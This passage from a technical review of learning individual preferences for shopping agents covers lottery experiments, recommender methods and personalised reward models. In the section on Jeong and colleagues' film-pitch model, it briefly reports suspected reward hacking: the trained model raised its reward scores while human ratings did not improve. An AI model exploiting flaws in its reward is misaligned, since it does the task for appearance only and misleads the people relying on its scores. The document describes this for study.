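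Agents given a person's choices did better than agents given a human-written prompt. The difference was statistically significant but small, at less than half a question in 13. It looks larger relative to the 65% that an agent scored knowing nothing about the person, since the prompts added six points to that score and the choices added nine. Some of the new pairs of lotteries were so easy that there was little room to improve. On questions where one lottery was plainly better, the agent scored 99% with the choices and 95% with the prompt. On the harder questions, it scored 69% with the choices and 66% with the prompt.

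Two choices were enough to match the accuracy of the prompts if they came from the hard questions or from those designed to expose common inconsistencies in people's attitudes to risk. Two choices from easy questions raised accuracy only to 68%, since nearly everyone answers those the same way. If this carries over to shopping, an agent could show a new customer two well-chosen pairs of kettles instead of asking for a written description of their preferences.

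Claude predicted people's new choices about as well as a standard economic model did when both used the same 13 earlier choices. The economic model, which described each person's attitude to risk with a single number, predicted 75% of the new choices and Claude predicted 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A stronger language model might therefore do little better, because much of the remaining error may come from people choosing inconsistently.

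### Why the prompts did worse

Claude wrote a description of a person's preferences based on their choices, following the same instructions that the person had received. A second agent used this description to predict 73% of the new choices, which was significantly better than with the human-written prompts and statistically indistinguishable from using the choices themselves. English could apparently convey most of the useful information, but people had trouble writing it down, even with their choices in front of them.

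Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters and the human ones 239. Words such as "expected" and "value" appeared seven times as often in Claude's prompts, while "highest" and "chance" appeared five times as often in the human ones. The human prompts may have been worse because people didn't know how they made their choices, lacked the words to describe risk or wanted to finish quickly, and the experiment can't fully separate these explanations. The gap was smaller for people who were more patient and more comfortable with AI, which suggests that effort and practice mattered.

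When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote led to 71% accuracy, no better than the prompts people wrote themselves. GPT-5.4 reached 74% with Claude's prompts, so its weakness was in writing the prompts. This matters for designing personalised reward models because a written summary of past behaviour can be almost as informative as the record, but only if the summary is good.

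People whose choices were less consistent gained more from having the agent learn from those choices. Some of the lottery questions tested for a kind of inconsistency that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. For example, a person may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, so under standard theory the preference should stay the same. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed no such inconsistencies. Each additional inconsistency was associated with a fall in accuracy of 4.1 points for the prompt agent and 2.6 points for the agent that learned from choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that less consistent people have more complicated preferences, which they can act on but not state.

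The averages also hide differences between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, prompts for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Some of this variation is luck, because with 13 questions a single correct guess moves a person's score by nearly eight percentage points.

Participants could not reliably tell which method suited them. When they had to delegate their decisions to one of the two agents, 56% of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the better one, which was not significantly above the 50% expected by chance. Because luck also affected the results, even people who knew their own preferences perfectly would not have scored 100%. But those who chose the prompt agent expected it, on average, to do better, when on average it did worse. Letting customers decide whether an agent should follow their stated preferences or their past choices is therefore a weaker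 safeguard than it might seem.

Agents given both a person's prompt and their choices do not consistently follow either one. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49% of the time.

It's hard to know how far these results apply to shopping, because some differences between lotteries and products would make written instructions less useful in a shop, while others would make past choices less useful. Prizes and probabilities describe a lottery completely, and one number captures much of a person's attitude to risk. Kettles vary in many more respects, some of them hard to name, so written instructions might do worse. But several of the new lotteries were slightly altered versions of the earlier ones, or the same lotteries with prizes ten times larger. A shop rarely has such a close match in its records, and may have to infer which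 kettle someone would like from a blender they returned. Participants also wrote their instructions in one go, with no agent asking follow-up questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a good conversation would do against a purchase history.

### Skill at instructing an agent

If the quality of an agent's service depends on how well customers write instructions, better writers will get better service. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) isolated this skill in *Agentic Interactions* by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over the $4,000 difference, and neither side gained any of it if they failed to agree. Each participant wrote separate instructions for buying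 and selling, and could simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting. They earned a larger bonus when their agents secured a larger share.

Outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, even though everyone wanted as much of the $4,000 as possible and differences in taste should not have affected the results. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no access to this information. Numerical representations of the prompts' text explained 63%. Using more capable models made little difference. Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the underlying skill of getting an agent to pursue one's own goal.

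The experiment shows that wanting something clearly is not enough to get an agent to deliver it. It does not measure how well people describe their tastes, because a good haggling prompt is mostly strategy, such as when to make a concession. A shopping agent that relied only on instructions could serve two customers with identical tastes differently because one wrote better prompts. Learning from behaviour might narrow that difference, though it would favour customers with long purchase histories over newcomers.

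### What written criteria miss

Claude's success with the lottery prompts might suggest that a good enough writer could put any preference into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on 2.8 million texts from coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Its 42 tasks include predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, whether a software project adopted a piece of code and how many votes readers gave a story.

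For each task, Spangher and colleagues built three kinds of predictor of human decisions. The first used only programs that check features of the text, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The second added rubrics, with a language model scoring each text on criteria such as "every inference warranted, no jumps". The third was a language model trained on the texts and the human decisions as well as the scores, so it could learn patterns that nobody had written down. If the third predicts decisions better than the second, the written criteria are missing something. Spangher and colleagues call the difference the articulability gap.

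Accuracy here is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, so guessing gives 0.5. For votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the rubrics reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The rubrics captured 0.165 of the full model's 0.292 gain over guessing, or 57%. In coding, mathematics, law and journalism, rubrics generally captured at least 85% of the gain, compared with 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Votes on one Reddit joke forum were surprisingly easy to capture, with rubrics covering such things as misdirection accounting for about 85% of the gain.

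Adding criteria to the rubric, improving their wording and using stronger judges all failed to close the gap. Spangher and colleagues used language models to search for criteria in repeated rounds, and estimated how many remained undiscovered from how often each round produced something new. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by counting how many in a new catch already carry tags. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the projected limit was 0.668. The researchers also tried to remove misleading clues, such as the time of day at which somebody posted a story, which the full model could exploit without learning anything about quality. They claim only to have ruled out the rival explanations they tested, not to have shown that what remains is tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people share but struggle to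 express.

The gap affects which option a system would pick. When the rubrics and the full model disagreed about which of a group of academic papers would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the rubrics. The gap was wider when more people took part in each decision. Written criteria predicted experts' selections best and the votes of large communities worst.

None of this measures individual taste. Spangher and colleagues divide each preference into parts:

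preference = what programs can check + what rubrics can add + the articulability gap + noise and personal preference

The gap reflects taste that a community shares. Differences between individual readers fall into the last term, together with random error, and the study does not try to explain them. If thousands of shoppers liked the look of a kettle for reasons they couldn't express, that would contribute to the gap, whereas a dislike of its rattle that only Ben had would count as noise.

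The study is therefore stronger evidence against relying on written rubrics than for personalisation. A generic reward model trained on enough people's choices could learn the shared tastes that the rubrics miss, without knowing who the customer is. The results also make it unsafe to generalise from the lotteries, where a good written description did almost as well as the choices behind it. Kettles may resemble the lotteries, since capacity, price and noise level are easy to write down, while clothes and furniture may be more like the stories. Researchers would need many choices from the same person, a kind of record that shops already keep, to find out how much of that person's taste is hard to describe.

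## What purchase and click records reveal, and how recommender systems read them

A shop's records can cover years of choices that a customer made with their own money. Recommender systems have used such records since the early 1990s. Their methods are closely related to reward modelling, and one of them is the Bradley–Terry model with the user added as a variable.

### A vector for each customer and each product

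A shop can set out its records as a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product. Nearly every cell is empty, because no customer tries more than a sliver of the catalogue, and the recommender has to estimate what is missing. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the method that came to dominate this work. Matrix factorisation gives every user a short list of numbers, p, and every item a list of the same length, q. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results:

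predicted rating = q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

Suppose Ana, Ben and a third customer, Cleo, have rated four kettles from one to five stars, except that Ben has never tried the quiet $48 one.

| | Loud, $22 | Quiet, $48 | Loud, $60 | Quiet, $75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | ? | 1 | 5 |
| Cleo | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The system subtracts 3, the middle of the scale, from every rating. It then gives Ana the vector (1, 0) and Cleo the vector (1, 1) as arbitrary starting points, and finds kettle vectors that reproduce these adjusted ratings. Ana's rating of the $22 kettle is now +2 and Cleo's is +1, so the kettle's vector (a, b) must satisfy a = 2 and a + b = 1, which makes it (2, −1). The same steps give (0, 1) for the $48 kettle, (−1, −1) for the $60 one and (−2, 1) for the $75 one.

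Next, the system holds the kettle vectors fixed and solves for Ben's vector (c, d). His rating of the $22 kettle requires 2c − d = −2, and his rating of the $60 kettle requires −c − d = −2, so c = 0 and d = 2. This vector also reproduces his rating of the $75 kettle. For the kettle he hasn't tried, the system predicts a rating 0·0 + 1·2 = 2 above the middle of the scale, or five stars.

In this example, a kettle's first number falls as its price rises, and its second is positive only if it is quiet. So Ben's vector describes someone who doesn't mind the price and loves quiet, although nobody entered any prices or noise levels. Different starting vectors could have led to the same predictions with numbers that a reader couldn't interpret. Koren and colleagues found that the main dimensions in film ratings were partly interpretable. One ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious drama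 with strong female leads, and another from mainstream films to quirky independent ones.

Real ratings never fit so neatly. Systems typically use 20 to 100 numbers per person and choose the vectors that minimise

sum over known ratings of [(rating − q · p)² + λ(|p|² + |q|²)]

The λ term penalises large numbers, which stops one odd rating from giving a customer an extreme vector. The system can alternate between products and customers, as above, or take one rating at a time and adjust both vectors slightly to reduce the error.

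Much of the variation in ratings is unrelated to individual taste, so Koren and colleagues add an overall average, an item offset and a user offset to the dot product q · p. In their example, films average 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe, a critical viewer, rates films 0.3 below average. The estimate is therefore 3.9 before accounting for whether Joe likes that sort of film. A generic reward can learn the average and the item offset. The user offset shifts all of Joe's predictions equally, so it never changes which film ranks first for him. Only the dot product can rank two kettles in opposite orders for Ana and Ben.

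Even good vectors predict ratings with large errors. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, started a public contest using more than 100 million ratings from about 500,000 customers. Its own system was typically wrong by 0.95 stars, and a team had to reduce that to 0.86 to win the million-dollar prize. By 2008, Koren's team had come close by combining over 100 sets of predictions.

### Learning from purchases and clicks

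Few people rate everyday purchases such as kettles, so most of a shop's evidence is implicit feedback, meaning records of behaviour such as purchases and clicks. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) explains why methods designed for ratings do badly on this evidence. Behaviour records contain almost no negative evidence. Someone who never watched a programme may dislike it or may never have heard of it, and a system trained only on what people watched would have only positive examples. Viewing counts also mean something different from ratings. A viewer may watch a favourite film once and a mediocre series every week, so a high count makes it more certain that she likes something but doesn't show how much.

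Hu and colleagues therefore split each record into a preference and a confidence. The preference is 1 if the person has ever bought or watched the item and 0 otherwise. The confidence is

c = 1 + αr

where r is the number of times, and α = 40 worked well in their tests. A product that Ben bought once gets a confidence of 41, one he bought twice gets 81, and one he never bought gets 1. Training minimises c × (preference − q · p)², with the usual penalty on large numbers, over every combination of customer and product, including the empty cells. The system thus treats a missing purchase as weak evidence of dislike, which similar customers' purchases can outweigh. A big shop has billions of cells, but the alternating method can calculate the effect of an entirely empty table once and then correct it for each customer's few purchases.

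The test used four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 television boxes. Hu and colleagues ranked about 17,000 programmes for each box, then measured how far down the list they had placed the programmes people watched the following week, leaving out any they had already watched. On average, these programmes came 16.5% of the way down a list ordered by popularity and 8.4% of the way down the best personalised list. A random list would average 50%. With 100 numbers per user, removing the confidence weights worsened the result from 8.6% to 10.5%.

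The popularity list, which is the same for everybody, achieved 81% of the best personalised list's improvement over chance. Generic rankings compare well with personalised ones in markets where most people want the same few things.

*BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) brought recommenders closer to reward modelling. Its method, Bayesian Personalised Ranking, trains on pairs of products. If Ben bought product i and not product j, the method assumes that he prefers i. It then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the gap between Ben's scores for the two products and trains as a reward model does, with a penalty on large weights. The scores can be dot products, as in matrix factorisation. Suppose the kettle vectors above had come from this method. The $22 kettle would score 2 units higher than the $48 one for Ana, and the $48 one would score 4 units higher for Ben, so a system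 using these vectors would buy each of them the right kettle. These are the same tastes that produced the pooled reward's mistake in the earlier calculation.

The method's labels are weak because Ben may never have seen product j, whereas an annotator who compares two responses has read both. The method also produces far more comparisons than there are purchases. In one test, data from an online shop with 10,000 customers, 4,000 products and 426,612 purchases yielded about 1.7 billion triples of a customer, a bought product and an unbought one. Rendle and colleagues therefore drew triples at random, which made training much faster than going through one customer at a time.

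They also calculated a ceiling for generic rankings by fitting one shared ranking directly to the test answers. On a sample of Netflix data, the ceiling was 0.88, meaning that a generic ranking could place a film the user had rated above one they hadn't at most 88% of the time. Personalised methods beat the ceiling on both the shop and the Netflix data, including a simple method that matched products by how many customers they shared.

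This is good evidence that one ranking cannot serve everybody, but the result doesn't transfer directly to agents. The Netflix test predicted which films people would rate, which may include films they disliked. The shared ranking also didn't take account of any request. A generic reward for a shopping agent can at least use Ben's request for a kettle, which rules out most of the catalogue.

### Using the network of shared purchases

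Matrix factorisation connects similar customers indirectly, through the products they have in common. *LightGCN* (He, Li and colleagues, 2020) makes these connections explicit by treating the records as a network, with a line between each customer and each product they bought. Every customer and product starts with its own vector. In each round, the system replaces each customer's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors of the products they bought, and each product's vector with a weighted sum of its buyers' vectors. After two rounds, a customer's vector contains information from other people who bought the same things. The final vector averages the starting vector with those from every round, because after many rounds the customers' vectors become very similar.

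After two rounds, the influence of one customer on another is

1 / √(purchases by one × purchases by the other) × sum over shared products of (1 / number of buyers)

Buying the same obscure product is better evidence of similar taste than buying the same bestseller. Suppose Ben and Cleo have each bought four products, one of which they have in common. If ten people bought the shared product, Cleo's influence on Ben is 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.025. If a thousand people bought it, her influence is a hundred times smaller.

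He and colleagues created this design by removing parts of an earlier, more complicated graph method, and accuracy rose by about 16% on average across three datasets. They trained the vectors with the pairwise loss from Bayesian Personalised Ranking. On Amazon book data, lists of 20 recommendations contained 4.1% of the held-back books, compared with 3.4% for the earlier graph method. Picking 20 of the roughly 91,600 books at random would find 0.02%. However, a method without a graph did almost as well on these data, so the graph added little there. *LightGCN: Evaluated and Enhanced* (Kapralova, Pantea and Blahovici, 2023) reproduced the original findings. PARPO, a recent system for training agents, uses LightGCN.

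### New customers, new products and which question to ask

All these methods have trouble with cold start, when there is little or no data on a user or product. Koren and colleagues consider collaborative filtering generally more accurate than matching people with product descriptions, but worse for new users and products. To help with new users, they add a vector to the user's own for each item the person has browsed and each known attribute, such as an age group or a postcode. The system learns these vectors from other customers, so it can roughly guess a new customer's preferences before they have rated anything.

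Product descriptions help with new products. Koren and colleagues give the example of the radio service Pandora, whose analysts scored songs on hundreds of musical characteristics so that it could recommend songs nobody had yet played. A shop could do the same for a new kettle using its price and noise level in decibels. But descriptions still leave things out, and a specification sheet is unlikely to mention a rattle.

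The system can also ask the user questions, and the kettle example shows that some are more informative than others. Ben's rating of the $22 kettle gave the equation 2c − d = −2. His rating of the $75 kettle gives −2c + d = 2, which is the same equation with the signs reversed, so it would have added no information. His rating of the $60 kettle gave a different equation, which let the system solve for c and d.

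A system can work this out before it asks. For each possible question, it calculates how each answer would change its probabilities, weights the results by how likely each answer is, and picks the question expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. Suppose 60% of new customers have Ana's vector and 40% have Ben's. If the system always guesses "Ana" without asking anything, it is right 60% of the time. If it asks customers to choose between the loud $22 kettle and the quiet $48 one, 88% of people like Ana pick the loud one and 98% of people like Ben pick the quiet one, so guessing from the answer is right 92% of the time. If the choice is between the quiet $48 kettle and the loud $60 one, 73% of people like Ana and 98% of people like Ben pick the quiet one. "Ana" is still the better guess whichever kettle they pick, so accuracy stays at 60%.

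Ellis and Huang's hard and easy lottery questions showed the same contrast. An agent that can ask one informative question may not need a long purchase history, at least for a taste this simple.

### What a purchase does not show by itself

The methods above count every purchase as a sign of liking. Ben's returned blender would therefore move his vector closer to those of people who like loud blenders, unless the shop records returns separately and counts them as signs of dislike.

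What people buy also depends on things other than taste. Hu and colleagues mention that people buy gifts, buy products that disappoint them, and pass over products because of price or availability. In their television data, they gave less weight to programmes that followed one another on an unchanged channel, because the viewer might have fallen asleep. They also found that, except among the very lightest viewers, longer histories hardly made people easier to predict, possibly because several people often share a heavily used television. Family shopping accounts have the same problem. Repeated behaviour is more reliable than a single event, but most people buy products such as kettles too rarely for a pattern to appear.

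Park, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *More Than What Was Chosen*, tried to measure how often choices fail to match a person's history. They had a language model score, from 1 to 7, how well each item an Amazon customer chose followed from that customer's earlier choices. The model rated roughly 30% of the choices as not following from the history. The researchers also had it score two random items for each choice, and in 32–40% of cases, depending on the type of product, at least one of them scored higher than the real choice. Human ratings correlated fairly well with the model's scores (0.71).

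These figures do not show that a third of choices were mistakes, since someone who buys a tent after years of buying cookery books may have taken up camping. Park and colleagues train their recommender to put less weight on choices that don't fit the history, which would filter out some gifts but also slow the system's response to a new hobby. Their method improved click-through rates in a live test, though clicks are ambiguous evidence of what people want.

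The effect of **position on the page** is easier to correct. Suppose a kettle at the top of the page gets 10 clicks from 100 visitors, and another in fifth place gets 4. If everyone looks at the top kettle but only one visitor in five looks as far as the fifth, about 20 people saw the lower kettle. Its click rate among those people is about 20%, twice that of the top kettle. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for position by dividing each click by the probability that the visitor saw the product, so a click in fifth place counts five times. The shop can estimate those probabilities by randomly swapping products' positions on a small share of visits.

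Such weights can make the data very noisy. If visitors have a one in a thousand chance of seeing a product, a single accidental click on it counts a thousand times. Developers therefore often cap the weights, which reduces the noise but adds some bias. *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2020) tested several versions that weight records by item popularity instead of position. With matrix factorisation on the film-rating dataset MovieLens, plain reweighting raised the share of held-back films that appeared in the top 20 from 12.9% to 13.4%, and the best version reached 14.1%. On Netflix data, plain reweighting lowered the share from 11.2% to 10.6%.

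**Popularity** also affects people differently, which one weight per product cannot capture. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a keen cyclist buys a bestselling bicycle for its tyres and speed, while an office worker buys the same bicycle because it is a bestseller. Their method, DICE, gives each customer and each product two vectors, one for interest and one for conformity, and adds the two dot products:

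score = interest · interest + conformity · conformity

The sum alone doesn't show how much interest and conformity each contributed to a purchase, so DICE compares the popularity of the product a person chose with that of one they didn't. If Ben buys a kettle with 4,000 sales over one with 40, he may have liked it better or followed the crowd. If he buys the one with 40 sales instead, interest probably explains the choice, because conformity would have pushed him the other way. DICE trains the interest vectors only on choices that went against popularity, and the conformity vectors on both kinds of choice. It starts with pairs that differ greatly in popularity, where the inference is safest, and adds closer pairs later.

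To test whether DICE had learned taste and not just popularity, Zheng and colleagues sampled test data in which popular and obscure films were about equally common. On MovieLens, DICE placed 16.3% of the held-back films in its top 20, against 14.1% for the best reweighting method. On Netflix data it placed 12.6%, against 11.2% for ordinary matrix factorisation. The gains are worthwhile, but DICE treats every influence except popularity as interest. If Ben chose the obscure kettle because it was half price that day, the effect of the discount is recorded in his interest vector. A follow-up, *Disentangled Causal Embedding With Contrastive Learning For Recommender System* (2023), notes that an item's category and quality also affect purchases, but still models only interest and conformity.

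It is also debatable whether a personalised reward should remove conformity. Someone who knows nothing about kettles may sensibly follow other buyers, and an agent that ignored popularity could serve her worse. Separating the two vectors at least lets the developer decide whether to keep conformity in the reward.

### When people choose what they don't want

Recommender systems that correct for position and popularity still rely on the revealed-preference assumption that people want what they freely choose. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a website to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could be more confident that the guest wanted more.

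Their model splits a person into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a considered self, which plans ahead. The person looks at a stream of items on a website. While the considered self is interested, each item is worth v on average, and the time it takes could have produced W elsewhere. After each item, the considered self stays interested with probability q. Separately, each item has a probability p of drawing the impulsive self on to the next one, even if the considered self wants to leave. On average:

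session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the considered self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the considered self keeps the person off the site altogether. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, raising the impulsive pull has these effects:

| Impulsive pull (p) | Average items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
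| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the person stays away) | 0 |

A company that used session length to measure satisfaction would increase the pull to 5/6, where sessions are longest but have no value to the user. Any further increase would make its keenest customers suddenly leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a company can change only the pull. Their model assumes that the company wants to make users happy but misreads the data.

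The company cannot detect the problem from session length. If it instead improved the content so that q rose to 14/15, with no impulsive pull, sessions would also average 15 items but be worth 7.5. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest combining behavioural data with other data, even in small amounts, to tell the two cases apart.

This is a theory about media feeds, and it doesn't measure how often shoppers act on impulse. It also assumes that a person's considered wishes are their real ones, which is reasonable but can't be established with data. For agents, it raises the question of whether to follow a person's impulses or their considered wishes. Ellis and Huang's experiment could not answer this, because an agent that faithfully copied somebody's impulses would have scored well in it. When a customer tells an agent to stop buying him crisps, his instruction may be a better guide than the order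 history that contradicts it. Returns and answers to questions such as "are you glad you bought this?" come after the impulse has passed, so they may deserve more weight than clicks.

### From scoring products to scoring an agent's work

A recommender ranks items that already exist, and the shop can store a vector for each one. An agent writes new text and takes new sequences of steps, so a reward model has to score something no customer has ever seen. The score also has to depend on the request, because Ben's vector still favours quiet kettles when he asks for a loud alarm clock.

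Flaws in a score also matter more when the score is used to train an agent. A recommender with a flawed score can only rank the wrong items too high in a fixed list, whereas a policy in training can keep generating new outputs until it finds some that score well because of the flaw.

In *Factual and Personalized Recommendations using Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Google researchers Jeong, Chow and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to feed recommender vectors into a language model. They used collaborative filtering on ratings of 62,423 films by 162,541 MovieLens users to learn a vector for each user and each film. They then trained a language model to write a short pitch for a given film to a given user. Small added layers, called adapters, converted the two vectors into a form the language model could process alongside the film's description.

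The personalisation reward takes the pitch, the film's vector and the user's vector, and returns a score. Jeong and colleagues fitted it with the Bradley–Terry formula on pairs of a tailored pitch and a plain description of the film, assuming that the tailored pitch was always more personal. A larger language model wrote the pitches and no user judged any of the text in the training pairs, so users' real preferences entered only through the vectors.

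They combined this reward with three others, which measured agreement with the film's description, general appeal, and relevance to a written summary of the user's tastes. The model trained on the combined score got −5.9 for personalisation, compared with −8.7 for a larger model that they only prompted. It also scored higher for factual accuracy, at 0.71 compared with 0.57, but slightly lower for relevance to the user's written tastes.

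Human ratings did not confirm the reward models' scores. When Jeong and colleagues trained a model on the personalisation reward alone, its personalisation score rose to −0.8, while models trained on any one of the other rewards scored −6.4 or lower. Human raters gave it 3.96 for personalisation and the others between 3.92 and 3.94, a difference well within the margin of error. They also found its pitches the least appealing, although the appeal reward had scored them highest. The model trained only for factual accuracy got the lowest human rating for accuracy. Jeong and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing the task better.

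The experiment showed that vectors learned from ratings can feed a reward for text that didn't exist when people gave those ratings. But the film was fixed before the language model started writing, so the reward never scored a search or a choice between products. Factorised reward models also compute the item vector from the text itself and learn the user vector from comparisons of responses. To score a whole shopping trajectory, a reward model would have to evaluate, for example, whether the agent should have asked Ben about noise or inferred the answer from the blender he returned. Ordinary purchase records contain no examples of customers making that judgment.

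## Reward models fitted to individual people's comparisons

Since 2024, researchers have built personalised reward models that describe the user with a few weights, a hidden vector, a written summary or a rubric. Most of these models learn from pairs of chatbot answers, each marked with the answer a particular person preferred.

### Shared scores with personal weights

A factorised reward has the form

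r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here φ is a neural network that all users share. It takes the request x and the response y and outputs several numbers, each measuring a different quality of the response. The weights w_u set how much each quality counts for user u. As usual, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that the user prefers one to the other. This is matrix factorisation, except that the network computes the item's vector from text and can therefore score a response that nobody has rated. Because φ also depends on the request, loudness can lower the reward when the user wants a kettle and raise it when they want an alarm clock.

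*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced PReF, a method for fitting reward models to individual people's comparisons. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presented a similar method.

The kettles from the recommender example show how the weights change. Suppose φ computes the same two numbers for each kettle, one for cheapness and one for quietness, from its product description. Ben is a new customer, so the system starts him with the most common taste, Ana's (1, 0), which counts price and ignores noise. A simple way to learn from each of his choices is

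new w = old w + ½ × (1 − p) × [φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)]

where p is the probability that the old weights gave to the choice he made. An unexpected choice therefore changes the weights more than an expected one.

Ben first picks the quiet $75 kettle, (−2, 1), over the loud $60 one, (−1, −1). The difference is (−1, 2), so the old weights put the reward gap at −1 and the probability of this choice at 27%. The update adds ½ × 0.73 × (−1, 2), which makes his weights (0.63, 0.73). Two more choices have these effects:

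| Ben's choice | Weight on price | Weight on quietness | Predicted chance that he prefers the quiet $48 kettle to the loud $22 one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.00 | 0.00 | 12% |
| Quiet $75 over loud $60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 55% |
| Quiet $48 over loud $22 | 0.18 | 1.18 | 88% |
| Quiet $48 over loud $60 | 0.22 | 1.26 | 89% |

The third choice changes the weights little because the quiet kettle was also the cheaper one, and the model already gave it a 93% chance of being chosen. PReF and LoRe fit the weights to all of a person's answers at once instead of taking one step per answer, but they learn from the same differences.

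The system can learn a lot about Ben from three answers because it has only two numbers to estimate. Recognising quietness in a product description is harder, but φ has already learned to do that from other people's comparisons. A separate reward model for Ben would have to learn both from his answers alone. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, such single-user models needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF. This advantage depends on φ covering the qualities that matter to the new person. If no earlier customer cared about rattles, φ may not detect them, and then no set of weights can express Ben's dislike of them.

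### How PReF and LoRe learn the shared scores

PReF starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, recording which response the user preferred. Singular value decomposition approximates this table with a short vector for each user and each pair. PReF initialises training with these vectors, then adjusts the network and the user weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It also penalises large user weights. Without a penalty, doubling every φ and halving every weight would leave all predictions unchanged, so the values could drift to extremes. Removing either the initialisation or the penalty made results much less stable across training runs.

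LoRe is simpler. In their experiments, Bose and colleagues took an existing reward model and trained only a new last layer, which outputs several scores instead of one. Each user's weights on these scores must be zero or more and add up to 1, which keeps the weights stable. But if one score rewards low prices, a customer who wants an impressively expensive gift cannot give it a negative weight, and needs a different score that rewards high prices.

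Both methods hold φ fixed for a new user and fit only the weights. PReF also chooses which comparisons to show. It tracks how precisely the answers so far determine the weights in each direction, then picks a comparison that tests the least certain direction. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

PReF's rule can waste a question, however. Suppose Ben has made only one choice, between the quiet $48 kettle and the loud $22 one. That answer shows how he trades price against quietness, so the least explored direction is the one in which both improve together. PReF would therefore next offer him a kettle that is cheaper and quieter than its rival, and nearly everyone would give the same answer. A system that also considered how other customers usually answer would avoid this question. PReF's method is also harder for a shop to use, because PReF writes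 pairs of responses that differ in exactly the direction being tested, while a shop has to find two real kettles that differ in that way.

### Results for factorised rewards

Shenfeld and colleagues needed several people's judgments of the same pairs of answers, which existing datasets rarely contain, so they simulated most of their users. In one dataset, language models played 84 users, each with two traits, such as a liking for long answers. The researchers also tested PReF with 28 volunteers, who each compared 15 pairs of answers so that it could fit their weights. Each volunteer then chose 15 times between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a version personalised with those weights. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. This is encouraging, given that PReF had learned its shared scores entirely from simulated users,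 but the test compared it only with no personalisation.

Another of their tests compared PReF with people's written instructions. It used PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries described how they wanted a language model to behave, then talked to 21 models and gave feedback on the answers. Answers that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five comparisons. But language models supplied the comparisons and judged the answers, so the result shows only that PReF matched the simulated users better.

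Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicted choices more accurately than a generic model trained on the same data, both for simulated users and for real people. For simulated users with very diverse tastes, LoRe predicted 93.8% of choices and the generic model predicted 86.4%. The researchers had simulated each user with a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is exactly the structure that LoRe assumes. For 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 66.5% and 63.7%. On PRISM they were 71.0% and 62.5%, although LoRe had fewer than four comparisons per person on average.

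The PRISM result is surprisingly good for so little data, but Lee and colleagues did not reproduce it when they retrained LoRe on a smaller language model. LoRe's accuracy on PRISM was then 60.0%, against 60.1% for their generic model. Bose and colleagues had built LoRe on a model already trained to predict preferences, which may explain some of the difference between the two results.

### Inferring a hidden vector in one pass

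Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, came before the factorised methods. It has two networks:

z_u = encoder(the user's comparisons)

r_u(x, y) = R(x, y, z_u)

The encoder takes a few of a person's comparisons and produces a hidden vector z_u, which the reward network R uses as an extra input. During training, the encoder produces a range of possible vectors for each user, and the system draws one at random. This encourages R to give sensible scores across the whole space of vectors, including those of people who were not in the training data.

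R can combine the user and the response in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. It could learn, for example, that some people mind noise only from appliances they use in the morning. But this flexibility requires more data, and the encoder can't be adjusted for a particular person because its weights are fixed after training. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, answers personalised with this method beat unpersonalised ones 78% of the time after five comparisons, and 80% after 10 or 20. PReF's win rate rose from 77% to 85%. Bose and colleagues likewise found that the hidden vectors hardly changed as users supplied more comparisons.

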